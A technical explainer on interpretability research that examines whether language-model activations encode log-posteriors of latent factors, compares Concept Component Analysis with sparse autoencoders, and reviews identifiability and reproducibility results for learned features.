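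5. The mixture now contains the log-posteriors of whole configurations. The **informational sufficiency** condition requires the context to almost determine every factor, so that the entropy H(z | x), which measures the remaining uncertainty, approaches zero. The probability of a configuration is then close to the product of the probabilities of its parts, and its logarithm splits into a sum with one term per factor.
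6. For the leftover to vanish, the **regularity** condition requires different tokens to imply similar distributions over the factors. More exactly, the total variation distance between p(z | y) and p(z | y₀), which is half the sum of their absolute differences, must shrink faster than 1/|log(1 − e^(−H))| as the entropy H approaches zero.

Liu, Gong and colleagues analyze only whole configurations, and they use somewhat different conditions to remove the leftover. Liu, Gao and colleagues contribute the split into separate factors, which matters a great deal for interpretation. Twenty binary factors have about a million configurations but only 40 separate log-posteriors. A feature for one configuration would describe the text completely, whereas a researcher would want a feature for a single property, such as "past tense".

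Several familiar findings follow if the formula holds. Two contexts that differ only in one binary factor have activations that differ along one direction, as in the arithmetic with "king" and "queen". Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activation, which shifts the factor's log-odds. A linear probe recovers the log-odds from the activation.

Liu, Gong and colleagues tested this with 27 concepts on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families. For each concept, they computed the average difference vector and trained a probe. Every probe aligned mainly with its own concept's difference vector, even when they used separate halves of the word pairs for the two steps. They also compared the result with a shuffled-label baseline. The alignment is weak evidence for log-posteriors in particular, because a classifier trained to separate two groups of vectors tends to align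 with the difference between them whatever the vectors encode.

### Do the conditions hold?

Diversity is the easiest condition to accept because a model has tens of thousands of tokens but usually a few thousand dimensions at most, and random initialisation makes exact linear dependence very unlikely. Liu, Gao and colleagues searched for suitable tokens in three Pythia models and found difference vectors that spanned nearly the whole space and were close to linearly dependent only in the last few dimensions.

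Informational sufficiency is much more doubtful. Early in a text, the speaker's intent is often unclear. In Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, the entropy of the author's type can still be 0.92 bits after one proposition, close to the 1 bit of a 50:50 choice. Some intentions never become clear, and Liu, Gong and colleagues themselves list intent and tone among the factors that may not be observable in the text. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a more realistic latent-variable model, in which a context determines only a set of core concepts and leaves the rest uncertain.

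Liu, Gao and colleagues support this condition with evidence from isolated words. They trained probes on the 27 concepts and measured the entropy of the probes' predictions, which was mostly below 0.15 bits for the two larger Pythia models. But the form of a word such as "accepted" shows its tense, so a probe's certainty about that word is little evidence of how well half a paragraph determines what the writer wants. The condition also applies to all factors together. If a text had 100 independent factors with 0.15 bits of uncertainty each, the total would be 15 bits, equivalent to roughly 33,000 equally likely configurations.

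The sheep example shows that the formula doesn't require certainty. Probabilities of 90% and 80% are far from certain, yet the formula is exact because tense and number are independent given the context. Near-certainty guarantees that multiplying the separate probabilities gives approximately the right probability, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the logarithm. Suppose a sentence is past and plural with a probability of 99%, and present and singular with a probability of 1%. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.01% for present and singular, which is too low by a factor of 100. The error is only 0.99 percentage points in the probability, but it is 4.6 in the natural logarithm. The error in the logarithm grows as the first reading becomes more certain.

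Regularity has a more basic problem. In the example, every verb form identifies both factors, so any two tokens imply completely different configurations and the condition fails as badly as possible. The formula is still exact, because the leftover is zero when the next token determines both factors. Most words are less informative. Suppose "quickly" is twice as likely in past-tense text as in present-tense text, "often" is equally likely in both, and the two tenses are equally common. When the probability of past tense rises from 90% to 99%, its log-odds rise by 2.40. According to the mixture, the log-ratio of "quickly" to "often" should then rise by 0.40. The leftover cancels nearly all of this increase, and the actual rise is 0.05, because "quickly" can never become more than twice as likely as it is in present-tense text, however certain the tense is.

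The regularity assumption removes such errors by requiring that tokens carry very little information about the factors. But then the token probabilities hardly depend on the factors, so the part of the activation that carries the factors shrinks along with the error. In *Concept Component Analysis*, the lemma that should eliminate the leftover term instead shows that the differences between averages of log p(z | x) approach zero, which are the terms the theorem keeps. *I Predict Therefore I Am* bounds the correct term using an extra "coverage" condition, but in the limit, that condition makes the relative probability of any two of the chosen tokens the same in every context. The approximation is informative only if the error shrinks faster than the mixture, and neither proof establishes this.

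Liu, Gong and colleagues also tried to measure the leftover in a real model. Their bound multiplies the total variation distance by |log ε|, where ε is the probability that the factors differ from their most likely configuration, and the theorem requires ε to be near zero. They turned the outputs of the 27 probes into a single distribution over concepts and estimated ε at 0.747, even though they took the fifth percentile, which favours the most certain cases. The resulting products were all below 0.09, which they present as support. The products are small partly because ε is large, which makes |log ε| small. With ε = 0.01 and the same distances, the largest product would be about 1.35. Normalising the probes together is also questionable, because a word can be both French and plural.

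The formula is therefore most believable for words that nearly identify a factor's value, such as inflected verbs. For other words it's a plausible approximation, but nobody has established how accurate it is.

### The output and the middle layers

The theorem applies only to the vector f(x) that the model multiplies by its output weights. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the prediction as softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where h_L is the residual stream after the last layer, LN is a normalisation step and W_U contains the output weights, so f(x) is LN(h_L). Most decompositions use activations from a middle layer, which several more rounds of attention and MLPs transform before the output, so the proof does not cover them. Liu, Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that linear representations of concepts often emerge in middle layers and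 sometimes weaken before the output.

The theorem also covers only the immediate next token. A factor with no bearing on that token gets a weight of zero in the mixture, even if it matters later. In code, an opening bracket may have little effect on the next few tokens, but the model has to close it eventually. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin et al., 2026) found that features differ in how much they influence future tokens, and that those with extremely high or low influence tend to relate to formal domains such as code. Features that the theorem leaves out may appear in a middle layer because they help predict later tokens.

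Separate evidence suggests that earlier layers represent posteriors too, but as plain probabilities. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight states influenced otherwise natural-looking text, and a linear regression on the residual stream recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the states. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a reason to expect this form. The probability of a future event is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the posterior, so it is exactly linear in the posterior. The log-posteriors arise because the softmax works with logarithms.

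A good linear fit can't easily distinguish a probability from its log-odds. For probabilities spaced evenly from 10% to 90%, their correlation is 0.99. The difference shows up near certainty, since the log-odds double between 99% and 99.99% while the probability barely changes.

### Concept Component Analysis

Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) is a method for undoing the mixture without labels. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder:

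ẑ = R(W_e f(x) + b_e)

f̂(x) = W_d ẑ + b_d

An SAE's encoder uses ReLU or TopK to set most strengths to zero. The theorem provides no reason for this step, because an invertible linear mixture has a linear inverse. ConCA's encoder is therefore linear except for R, a normalisation or dropout step that Liu, Gao and colleagues included to reduce overfitting.

They also changed the sparsity penalty. In an SAE, a strength of zero means that a feature is absent. A log-posterior of zero means a probability of one, so a penalty that pulled the log-posteriors towards zero would push every value of every factor towards certainty. ConCA penalises the exponentials instead, because exponentiating a log-posterior gives back the probability, which is close to zero for values that the text rules out:

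loss = ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖² + α Σⱼ exp(ẑⱼ)

If the dictionary has a unit for every value of every factor, the true probabilities always add up to the number of factors. In the sheep example they add up to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2, and they would still add up to 2 if both factors were certain. The penalty therefore can't favor the true solution for being sparse, though it can still discourage unnecessary units. The loss also doesn't force the exponentials of a factor's units to add up to one, so they aren't necessarily probabilities.

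Exponentials, which the theory recommends, made training unstable, so ConCA uses smoother functions that behave similarly for negative inputs. The main choice is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which grows only linearly for large inputs. When Liu, Gao and colleagues limited the activations of Pythia-70M to ranges where the exponential was safe, the exponential still scored slightly worse than softplus on their benchmark, with a correlation of about 0.70 compared with 0.73.

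### ConCA against sparse autoencoders

In the main experiments, dictionaries of 32,768 units were trained on the last hidden layer of five models, using text from the first 200 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The benchmark has 27 sets of counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words meant to differ in a single concept, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, a logistic classifier trained on the activations estimates the log-posterior. An algorithm then matches each concept to a different unit to make the correlations between the units and these estimates as high as possible, and the score is the average correlation.

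ConCA with layer normalisation scored roughly 0.70 to 0.80, and the SAEs mostly 0.60 to 0.70. The gap depends heavily on which versions one compares. The p-annealing SAE in this table changes the form of its sparsity penalty during training.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCA, layer normalisation | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
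| ConCA, batch normalisation | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| p-annealing SAE | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TopK SAE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

With batch normalisation, ConCA performed about as well as the best SAE, so much of its advantage seems to come from the type of normalisation, which the theorem doesn't cover. Liu, Gong and colleagues had also raised an SAE's score to 0.77 on Pythia-2.8B by adding a term that encourages features to vary together, while keeping the ReLU.

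The benchmark itself was derived from the same theorem, and it favours ConCA in at least two ways. Its target is a linear readout of the activation. ConCA's units are linear readouts too, apart from the normalisation, whereas an SAE's units are exactly zero on most tokens. The scoring also exponentiates every unit before computing the correlation, on the assumption that units are log-posteriors. An SAE feature whose strength rose exactly in line with the classifier's output would lose some of its correlation in this step. (So would a perfect log-posterior, since the classifier's output stays on the logarithmic scale.)

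Selecting from 32,768 units also raises every method's score by chance. The pronoun-possessive concept (such as "he" and "his") has only four word pairs, and all four SAEs scored above 0.9 on it in the earlier paper's tests on Pythia-2.8B. Scoring the same number of random directions would show how much of the average is due to chance.

Liu, Gao and colleagues added 23 concepts such as sentiment, politeness and truthfulness, and ConCA again did better. Some of the pairs for these concepts differ in more than the intended factor, though. For example, "oxygen" and "magic-power" are supposed to differ only in whether they are factual.

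ConCA also had a much lower reconstruction error than the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and its reconstructions changed Pythia-70M's predictions less. Those SAEs used about 32 active features per token, while ConCA could use all of its units. A linear encoder and decoder with more units than the activation has dimensions could copy the activation perfectly, so the comparison means little unless the methods are equally sparse.

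A fairer test used 113 classification datasets that another team had collected. Liu, Gao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features from each method, using 4 to 128 labelled examples. ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the difference was not statistically significant. On eight other datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example through translation or changed names, ConCA did better in nearly every case. These tests don't depend on the theorem, so they are better evidence that ConCA's features are useful, but they don't show that the features are log-posteriors of factors.

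## When the factors can be recovered from their mixture

A researcher who wants to separate factors such as tense and number in a real model has only the activations, and must infer both the directions and the factors from them. Fitting the data well isn't enough to determine either. If an activation is x = Az, where the columns of A are directions and z holds the factors' values, then x = (AR⁻¹)(Rz) for every invertible matrix R, so a different set of factors with different directions fits equally well. Identifiability theorems give assumptions on z that rule out every R except those that reorder or rescale the factors.

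### Rotating two factors

Take two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45°:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u and v have variance one, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since uncorrelated variables with a joint Gaussian distribution are independent, u and v are also two independent Gaussian factors. We cannot tell from any amount of data whether it came from z₁ and z₂ or from u and v. If z₁ were tense and z₂ politeness, a method could return two blends of them and still fit the data perfectly. Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in factor analysis and called it factor rotation, as *Identifiability of latent-variable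 and structural-equation models* (2023) recounts.

Suppose instead that each factor is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The samples lie on the four corners of a square. The rotated variables are still uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because v must be 0 whenever u is √2. The only rotations and reflections that preserve independence are those that swap the factors, flip their signs, or both. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact by searching for directions whose strengths are independent. According to *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022), if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, only their order and scale remain undetermined.

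That guarantee requires the factors to be independent, which topic, intent and style are not, and to mix linearly. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a counterexample for nonlinear mixing. Stretching the factors until their distribution is a round Gaussian cloud, rotating the cloud, and undoing the stretching produces new variables with exactly the same distribution as the original factors, but each is a blend of them. One remedy is to assume structural sparsity, which means, roughly, that each factor affects only some of the observed numbers. This assumption is hard to justify for the residual stream, whose individual axes have no special role.

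### Sparse strengths

Sparsity of the factors themselves can make recovery possible even when there are more factors than dimensions. Suppose the directions are known and every activation uses at most k of them. If an activation had two different readings, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, no such combination exists and the reading is unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states this condition as a spark greater than 2k, where the spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions. The three directions in the plane from the earlier example have a spark of 3. That is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which is why (1.2, 1.6) had two exact readings.

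Computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for a large dictionary. A faster test uses the coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two directions. A decomposition into k active features is unique if the coherence times 2k − 1 is below one. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.0325, so the test cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active features per token. SAEs of that size often use 40. A dictionary that fails the test may still give unique decompositions, because the test is stricter than necessary.

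Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because the models' features are correlated. They describe one way around this, which is to fine-tune the language model together with the SAE while forcing the directions to be nearly perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

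When the directions are unknown too, the data must also contain enough different combinations of features. Two features that always occur together can't be told apart, as with "red" and "triangle" in the driving manual.

### Change over time

Even Gaussian factors can be recovered if their variances change differently over time. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent, with variances of 4 and 1 in one stretch of text and 1 and 4 in the next, equally long stretch. The mixtures u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the first stretch and −1.5 in the second. These covariances cancel when the data are pooled, but comparing the stretches shows that u and v are not independent factors.

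Time-contrastive learning extends this idea to nonlinear mixtures. It cuts a sequence into segments and trains a network to identify which segment each observation came from. To do this well, the network must represent how the factors' distributions differ between segments. Under the theory's conditions, its last hidden layer is a linear mixture of simple functions of the factors, such as their squares, and linear ICA can separate these. The method needs an invertible mixing function, factors that are independent within each segment, and enough segments across which the factors' variances change in different ways. If both variances rose from 1 to 4 together, the cloud would stay round and the ambiguity would remain.

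Sparse transitions use the links between one moment and the next. Let z₁ keep 90% of its previous value at each token and z₂ keep 10%, with fresh Gaussian noise of equal variance added to each. Each factor then depends only on its own past. In the rotated variables, the same process is

uₜ = 0.5uₜ₋₁ + 0.4vₜ₋₁ + noise

vₜ = 0.4uₜ₋₁ + 0.5vₜ₋₁ + noise

The two descriptions fit equally well, but the second needs four links instead of two. Choosing the one with fewer links recovers z₁ and z₂, provided the true process is sparse. The factors must also behave differently over time. If each kept 50% of its previous value, u and v would also need only two links.

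### A causal model across and within tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, combined several of these assumptions in a model of language-model activations:

xₜ = A zₜ

zₜ = Σ_τ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ

The first line describes linear mixing. The second is a structural equation, which gives each factor's value in terms of its causes. B_τ contains the influences of factors τ tokens earlier; for example, an adjective can make a later noun more likely. M contains influences among factors at the same token, such as one from "month" to "full date", and these influences cannot form a cycle. The noise εₜ is independent across factors and tokens.

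Their identifiability result adapts an earlier theorem for nonlinear mixing. If a learned model reproduces the distribution of the activations exactly, and does so with as few links as possible, its factors are the true ones up to order and scale. The result has three conditions, and a fourth for recovering the direction of the links:

- The factors have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere.
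- Changing an earlier factor alters the distribution of the later ones in sufficiently many different ways.
- In the network of direct dependencies, no factor has a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours.
- Any two factors linked within a token have different sets of influences from earlier tokens.

The preference for few links is essential because redefining the factors can always remove the same-token influences. The variables z′ = (I − M)z, where I is the identity matrix, have no links within a token and fit the data equally well with the mixing matrix A(I − M)⁻¹. Song and colleagues tested their method on a process with three factors, whose matrices have six non-zero coefficients, four between tokens and two within them. Rewriting the process without same-token links takes seven, so a difference of one coefficient decides between two quite different accounts of the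 same data.

The training loss has three parts:

loss = ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α‖ε̂ₜ‖₁ + β(Σ_τ ‖B_τ‖₁ + ‖M‖₁)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error of a linear encoder and decoder. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the estimated noise, which is what remains of each factor after subtracting the influences on it. The third penalises the coefficients in B and M to keep the links sparse. The absolute values in the second term correspond to Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Song and colleagues chose it because Gaussian noise would bring back the rotation ambiguity. For example, rotating (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) leaves the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values to 1.41.

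However, Laplace noise violates the theorem's conditions. Its density isn't smooth because it has a kink at zero. On either side of zero, the log-density is linear, so the second and third derivatives that the variability condition relies on are zero. Ordinary ICA can still justify part of the method, because independent non-Gaussian noise determines the product A(I − M)⁻¹, but separating A from M still depends on sparsity.

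### From synthetic data to Pythia

On the three-factor process, the method closely recovered both matrices and the factors. Song and colleagues then generated data with up to 1,024 factors and trained on 50 million samples. The mean correlation between the estimated factors and their matched true factors was about 0.9. One earlier method from causal representation learning ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another could not go beyond 16. The new method is faster because its linear model avoids the large matrices of derivatives that the others compute at every step. These tests are good evidence that the optimisation works, but the data came from the same model that the method assumes.

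On *SAEBench*, the method scored about as well as ordinary SAEs:

| Method | Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | Sparse probing | Absorption (lower is better) | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.0110 | 0.656 | 0.014 | 0.679 |
| TopK SAE | 0.0097 | 0.714 | 0.028 | 0.682 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.674 | 0.014 | 0.688 |

It's unclear which model the last row describes, because the paper's appendix lists the same four scores for a simpler version without links between tokens, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Either way, the benchmark doesn't test the method's main contribution, the relations between factors.

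Song and colleagues used texts with a known pattern, such as court rulings in which "APPEALS" precedes "AFFIRMED". They divided the coefficient for the expected link by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. Their method scored 19.95 on legal text, compared with 0.54 for a regression fitted to standard SAE features. The scores were 8.63 and 0.94 for XML files, and 2.66 and 0.74 for emails. Part of this gap probably comes from their method's sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so reduces the standard deviation. They describe no such penalty for the regression.

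They also trained the method on activations from Pythia-160m, using 50 million tokens, 3,072 factors and influences from up to 20 tokens back. The strongest relations include these:

- Nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" lead to the nouns they modify, such as "brands", with a coefficient of 0.81.
- Words from official contexts, such as "senate", lead to formal verbs such as "deny" and "order" (0.99).
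- Within a token, signs of a coding format lead to the content of that format (0.16), and a month leads to a full date (0.02).

These relations are plausible, but they come from fitting the activations, not from changing one factor and observing another. Counting word pairs in the text would reveal many of the same regularities. The coefficients are also hard to compare because the theory doesn't fix each factor's scale. For example, doubling the scale of the adjective factor would halve the 0.81 coefficient. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their clearest relations follow explicit syntactic structures, as in legal documents and code.

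The inconsistent labels are a more serious reason for doubt. Feature 1657, the source of the 0.99 link, is labeled as official words in one table and as XML tags such as "UTF-8" in another table with the same settings. Feature 2592's labels across the published examples include a court's location, "research", "magazine" and "module". If these labels are right, features like these do not each represent a single factor.

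### Conditions that nobody can check

Most of the theorem's conditions concern the true factors, which nobody can observe in a real language model. A researcher can test whether the estimated noise terms are independent, and a clear failure would count against the fitted model. But the penalty makes the estimated links sparse whether or not the true ones are. The fitted model also cannot match the distribution of the activations exactly, since every SAE leaves some reconstruction error.

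The theorem fits even less well when there are more factors than dimensions. It requires an invertible mixing function, but a linear map from 3,072 factors to Pythia's 768 dimensions has no inverse. Song and colleagues argue in a footnote that the map is effectively invertible if the factors are sparse, as in the theory of overcomplete dictionaries. But sparsity contradicts the theorem's first condition, because sparse factors are exactly zero on most tokens, and a density that is smooth and positive everywhere gives exact zeros a probability of zero. The proof could apply at most to the version with 768 factors, which was also the least stable to train.

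Other theories assume more factors than dimensions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) suppose that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M. They also require that no 2K directions are close to linearly dependent, and that every combination of K directions occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, the dictionary is unique for its size and sparsity. Any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some activations.

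Some combinations of features never occur in language. For example, no word is both an Arabic preposition and a line of Python. Features also form hierarchies, as jazz implies music. Peng and colleagues show that the directions are then no longer unique. One can subtract a multiple of the "music" direction from the "jazz" direction and raise the strength of "music" on jazz texts to compensate. Both features remain active on the same texts, so we can recover when a feature is active but not its exact direction.

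Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a measurable condition. They take the features active on two tokens and check how close their directions are to perpendicular. If they are close enough for the token pairs that actually occur, and the features occur in varied combinations, two SAEs with low reconstruction error must have nearly the same feature directions and strengths. They define identifiability as this agreement between training runs, which can be checked without knowing the true factors. Recovering a unique set of true factors requires agreement, but agreement doesn't guarantee recovery, because two runs can learn the same wrong factors.

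Nelson and colleagues' most elaborate version computes the strengths in several steps instead of one. On synthetic data with 4,096 randomly chosen directions, 99.7% of the features active in at least one of two runs were active in both. On Pythia-160M the figure fell to 37.5%, slightly below the 39.8% of an ordinary TopK SAE, although this version had the lowest reconstruction error of all. They attribute the low agreement to the optimisation. Whatever the cause, the high agreement on synthetic data did not carry over to the real model.

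### The same data, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm paired the two SAEs' features one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

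Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One, active on abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, had a description that scored 0.865, but its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An interpretable feature found in one run can therefore be missing from another. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

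Their result doesn't prove that no unique list exists. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) distinguish identifiability from two other requirements: enough data, and training that gets close to the best solution. They compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features matched strictly after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close at 5 million. Song and colleagues also used 50 million tokens for Pythia.

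More data helps only up to a point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while roughly 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Even with ten billion training tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable. Removing the unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and many of them responded to word fragments or punctuation.

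The unstable features also lay in largely the same region of activation space in every run. This looks like the rotation ambiguity, with each run finding different axes for the same subspace. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that rotation ambiguity can produce instability, though not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

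The best evidence for a common set of features comes from Peng and colleagues. Their theory predicts that small SAEs find the most common features first and that larger ones keep them. In two models that compute one vector for a whole text, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. 26% to 59% of directions matched between SAEs trained on different datasets, compared with a median of 1% for principal components (the directions of greatest variance). These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they seem to, since Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between smaller SAEs. This suggests that common features are fairly reproducible and rare ones are not.

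### The geometry each design presupposes

Runs can also agree because they share an assumption. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the assumptions of each SAE design from the region of activation space in which a unit is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a unit can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK keeps only the units with the largest activations, which gives regions defined by angle. But because it fixes the number of active units, it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

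They tested the first limitation with clusters of points in a plane. On a cluster that no line could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU units had F1 scores of at most 0.5, where 1 means that a unit is active on the whole cluster and nothing else. On a cluster that a line could separate, the best units scored 1. The test of the second limitation used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no single small k worked for all five.

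Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limitations. Each unit has a reference point, and its strength depends on how close the activation is to that point compared with the other units' points. SpaDE isolated both kinds of cluster perfectly. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, it had units that matched individual parts of speech with F1 scores of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower.

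SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into several overly specialised units. The tests also used mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb. A sentence has a topic, a tense and a tone all at once, so their values don't form separate clusters the way nouns and verbs do.

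## What standard sparse autoencoders assume about neighbouring tokens

ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs suit different shapes of data, but they all encode each token's activation independently of its neighbours. Shuffling the activations across the whole training set would therefore leave the loss essentially unchanged. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues worked out what this implies about the factors behind a text.

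### The loss as a prior

For a text of T tokens, the loss is

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(aₜ)

where aₜ holds the feature strengths at token t and R is the sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the strengths. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the strengths given the activations is proportional to a likelihood times a prior, so its negative logarithm is a sum of two terms. If each activation is its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise, the squared error is the likelihood term, up to constants. The penalty then plays the part of the prior:

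P(a₁, …, a_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ R(aₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λR(aₜ))

Minimising the loss therefore means looking for the most probable strengths under this prior. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product with one factor per token, which makes the tokens independent. The factor has the same form everywhere, so the prior doesn't depend on a token's position.

If each of four tokens activates either a biology feature or a law feature with a strength of 1, the sequence biology, biology, biology, biology has a penalty of 4λ. Hardly any real text would produce the sequence biology, law, biology, law, but it has the same penalty.

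The other designs replace the penalty or add a constraint, but *Priors in Time* derives an independence prior for each of them:

| Design | Implied distribution at every token |
|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Each strength follows the same exponential distribution |
| TopK | Exactly k active features, with every set of k equally likely |
| BatchTopK | A varying number of active features, with a mean of k |
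| JumpReLU | A varying number of active features, with a mean that depends on the penalty's weight |

(An exponential distribution almost never gives exactly zero. The zeros in a ReLU SAE come from choosing the single most probable set of strengths.)

A false prior matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a topic feature is active on 10% of tokens overall, but on 95% of tokens that follow one where it was active. If the feature was active one token earlier and the current activation fits "active" and "inactive" equally well, the probability that it is still active should be 95%, but the independence prior leaves it at 10%. If the activation instead favours "active" by 1,000 to 1, the two probabilities are over 99.9% and 99.1%, and the difference hardly matters. So the prior doesn't stop a feature from being active throughout a long passage, as long as every activation in the passage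 provides enough evidence for it.

### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues compared the prior with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. For this they took the activations at the same position t in many texts, scaled each to length one, and computed

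d(t) = 1 / (average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs of different texts)

If the activations point along k perpendicular directions equally often, two randomly chosen activations point the same way with probability 1/k, and d(t) = k. In both models, d(t) rose steadily with position. Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations contain more concepts, so the number of features needed to explain an activation changes with its position.

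The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the case of k perpendicular directions, each activation contains only one feature, however large k is. A rising d(t) could mean that later activations each contain more features, or that texts with similar openings diverge while the number of features per activation stays the same. Either would contradict a prior that is identical at every position, but only the first would be a problem for a fixed sparsity budget.

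As a control, they shuffled the activations within each text to build a stationary surrogate, a copy of the data whose statistics don't depend on position. When they computed d(t) again on this copy, it was nearly constant. Since the surrogate contains exactly the same activations, the rise in the real data must come from their order.

They needed a different surrogate for autocorrelation, which they measured as the cosine similarity between an activation and one a fixed number of tokens earlier. In the real data, this similarity depended on both the position in the text and the distance between the tokens. The surrogate replaces each similarity with the average for its distance, so that token 50 and token 450 are equally similar to the tokens ten places before them. This removes the effect of position but keeps the average correlation between tokens. The comparison therefore tests whether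 the correlations change along the text, not whether the tokens are independent.

A projection test bears more directly on independence. Lubana and colleagues centred the activations and projected each one onto the span of the earlier ones, which is the set of all their weighted sums. With 500 earlier tokens, the projection kept up to 80% of the variance.

Some of that is automatic, because Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions. On average, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance, and 2,304 linearly independent ones would capture all of it. The result for shorter contexts is more impressive. The curves fitted in the conference version of *Priors in Time* give between 55% and 59% for 100 tokens, while 100 random directions would capture about 4% in Gemma.

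But activations from an unrelated document would also do better than random directions, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. The paper's baselines, random directions and the first token, don't measure this effect. Lying in the span is also a weaker condition than being predictable, because the projection uses the current activation to choose the weights. Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), separates a predictable part of each activation from a new part. A version with only the predictable part explained 29% to 40% of the variance in Gemma's activations.

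### Nearby activations with different features

A fixed set of k SAE features can only produce reconstructions in a k-dimensional region. If the activations around some point fill more than k dimensions, the SAE can keep its error low only by using different sets of features for nearby points. In such cases, Lubana and colleagues predict support switching, a change in the set of active features (the support) between nearby points.

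For example, an SAE might have a feature direction every 10° in a plane and a budget of one active feature. An activation at 4.9° is closest to the direction at 0°, and one at 5.1° is closest to the direction at 10°. The SAE reconstructs each with a squared error below 1% of its squared length. The two activations are almost identical but share no active feature. If the SAE instead had two perpendicular directions and a budget of two, both activations would have the same active features at nearly the same strengths.

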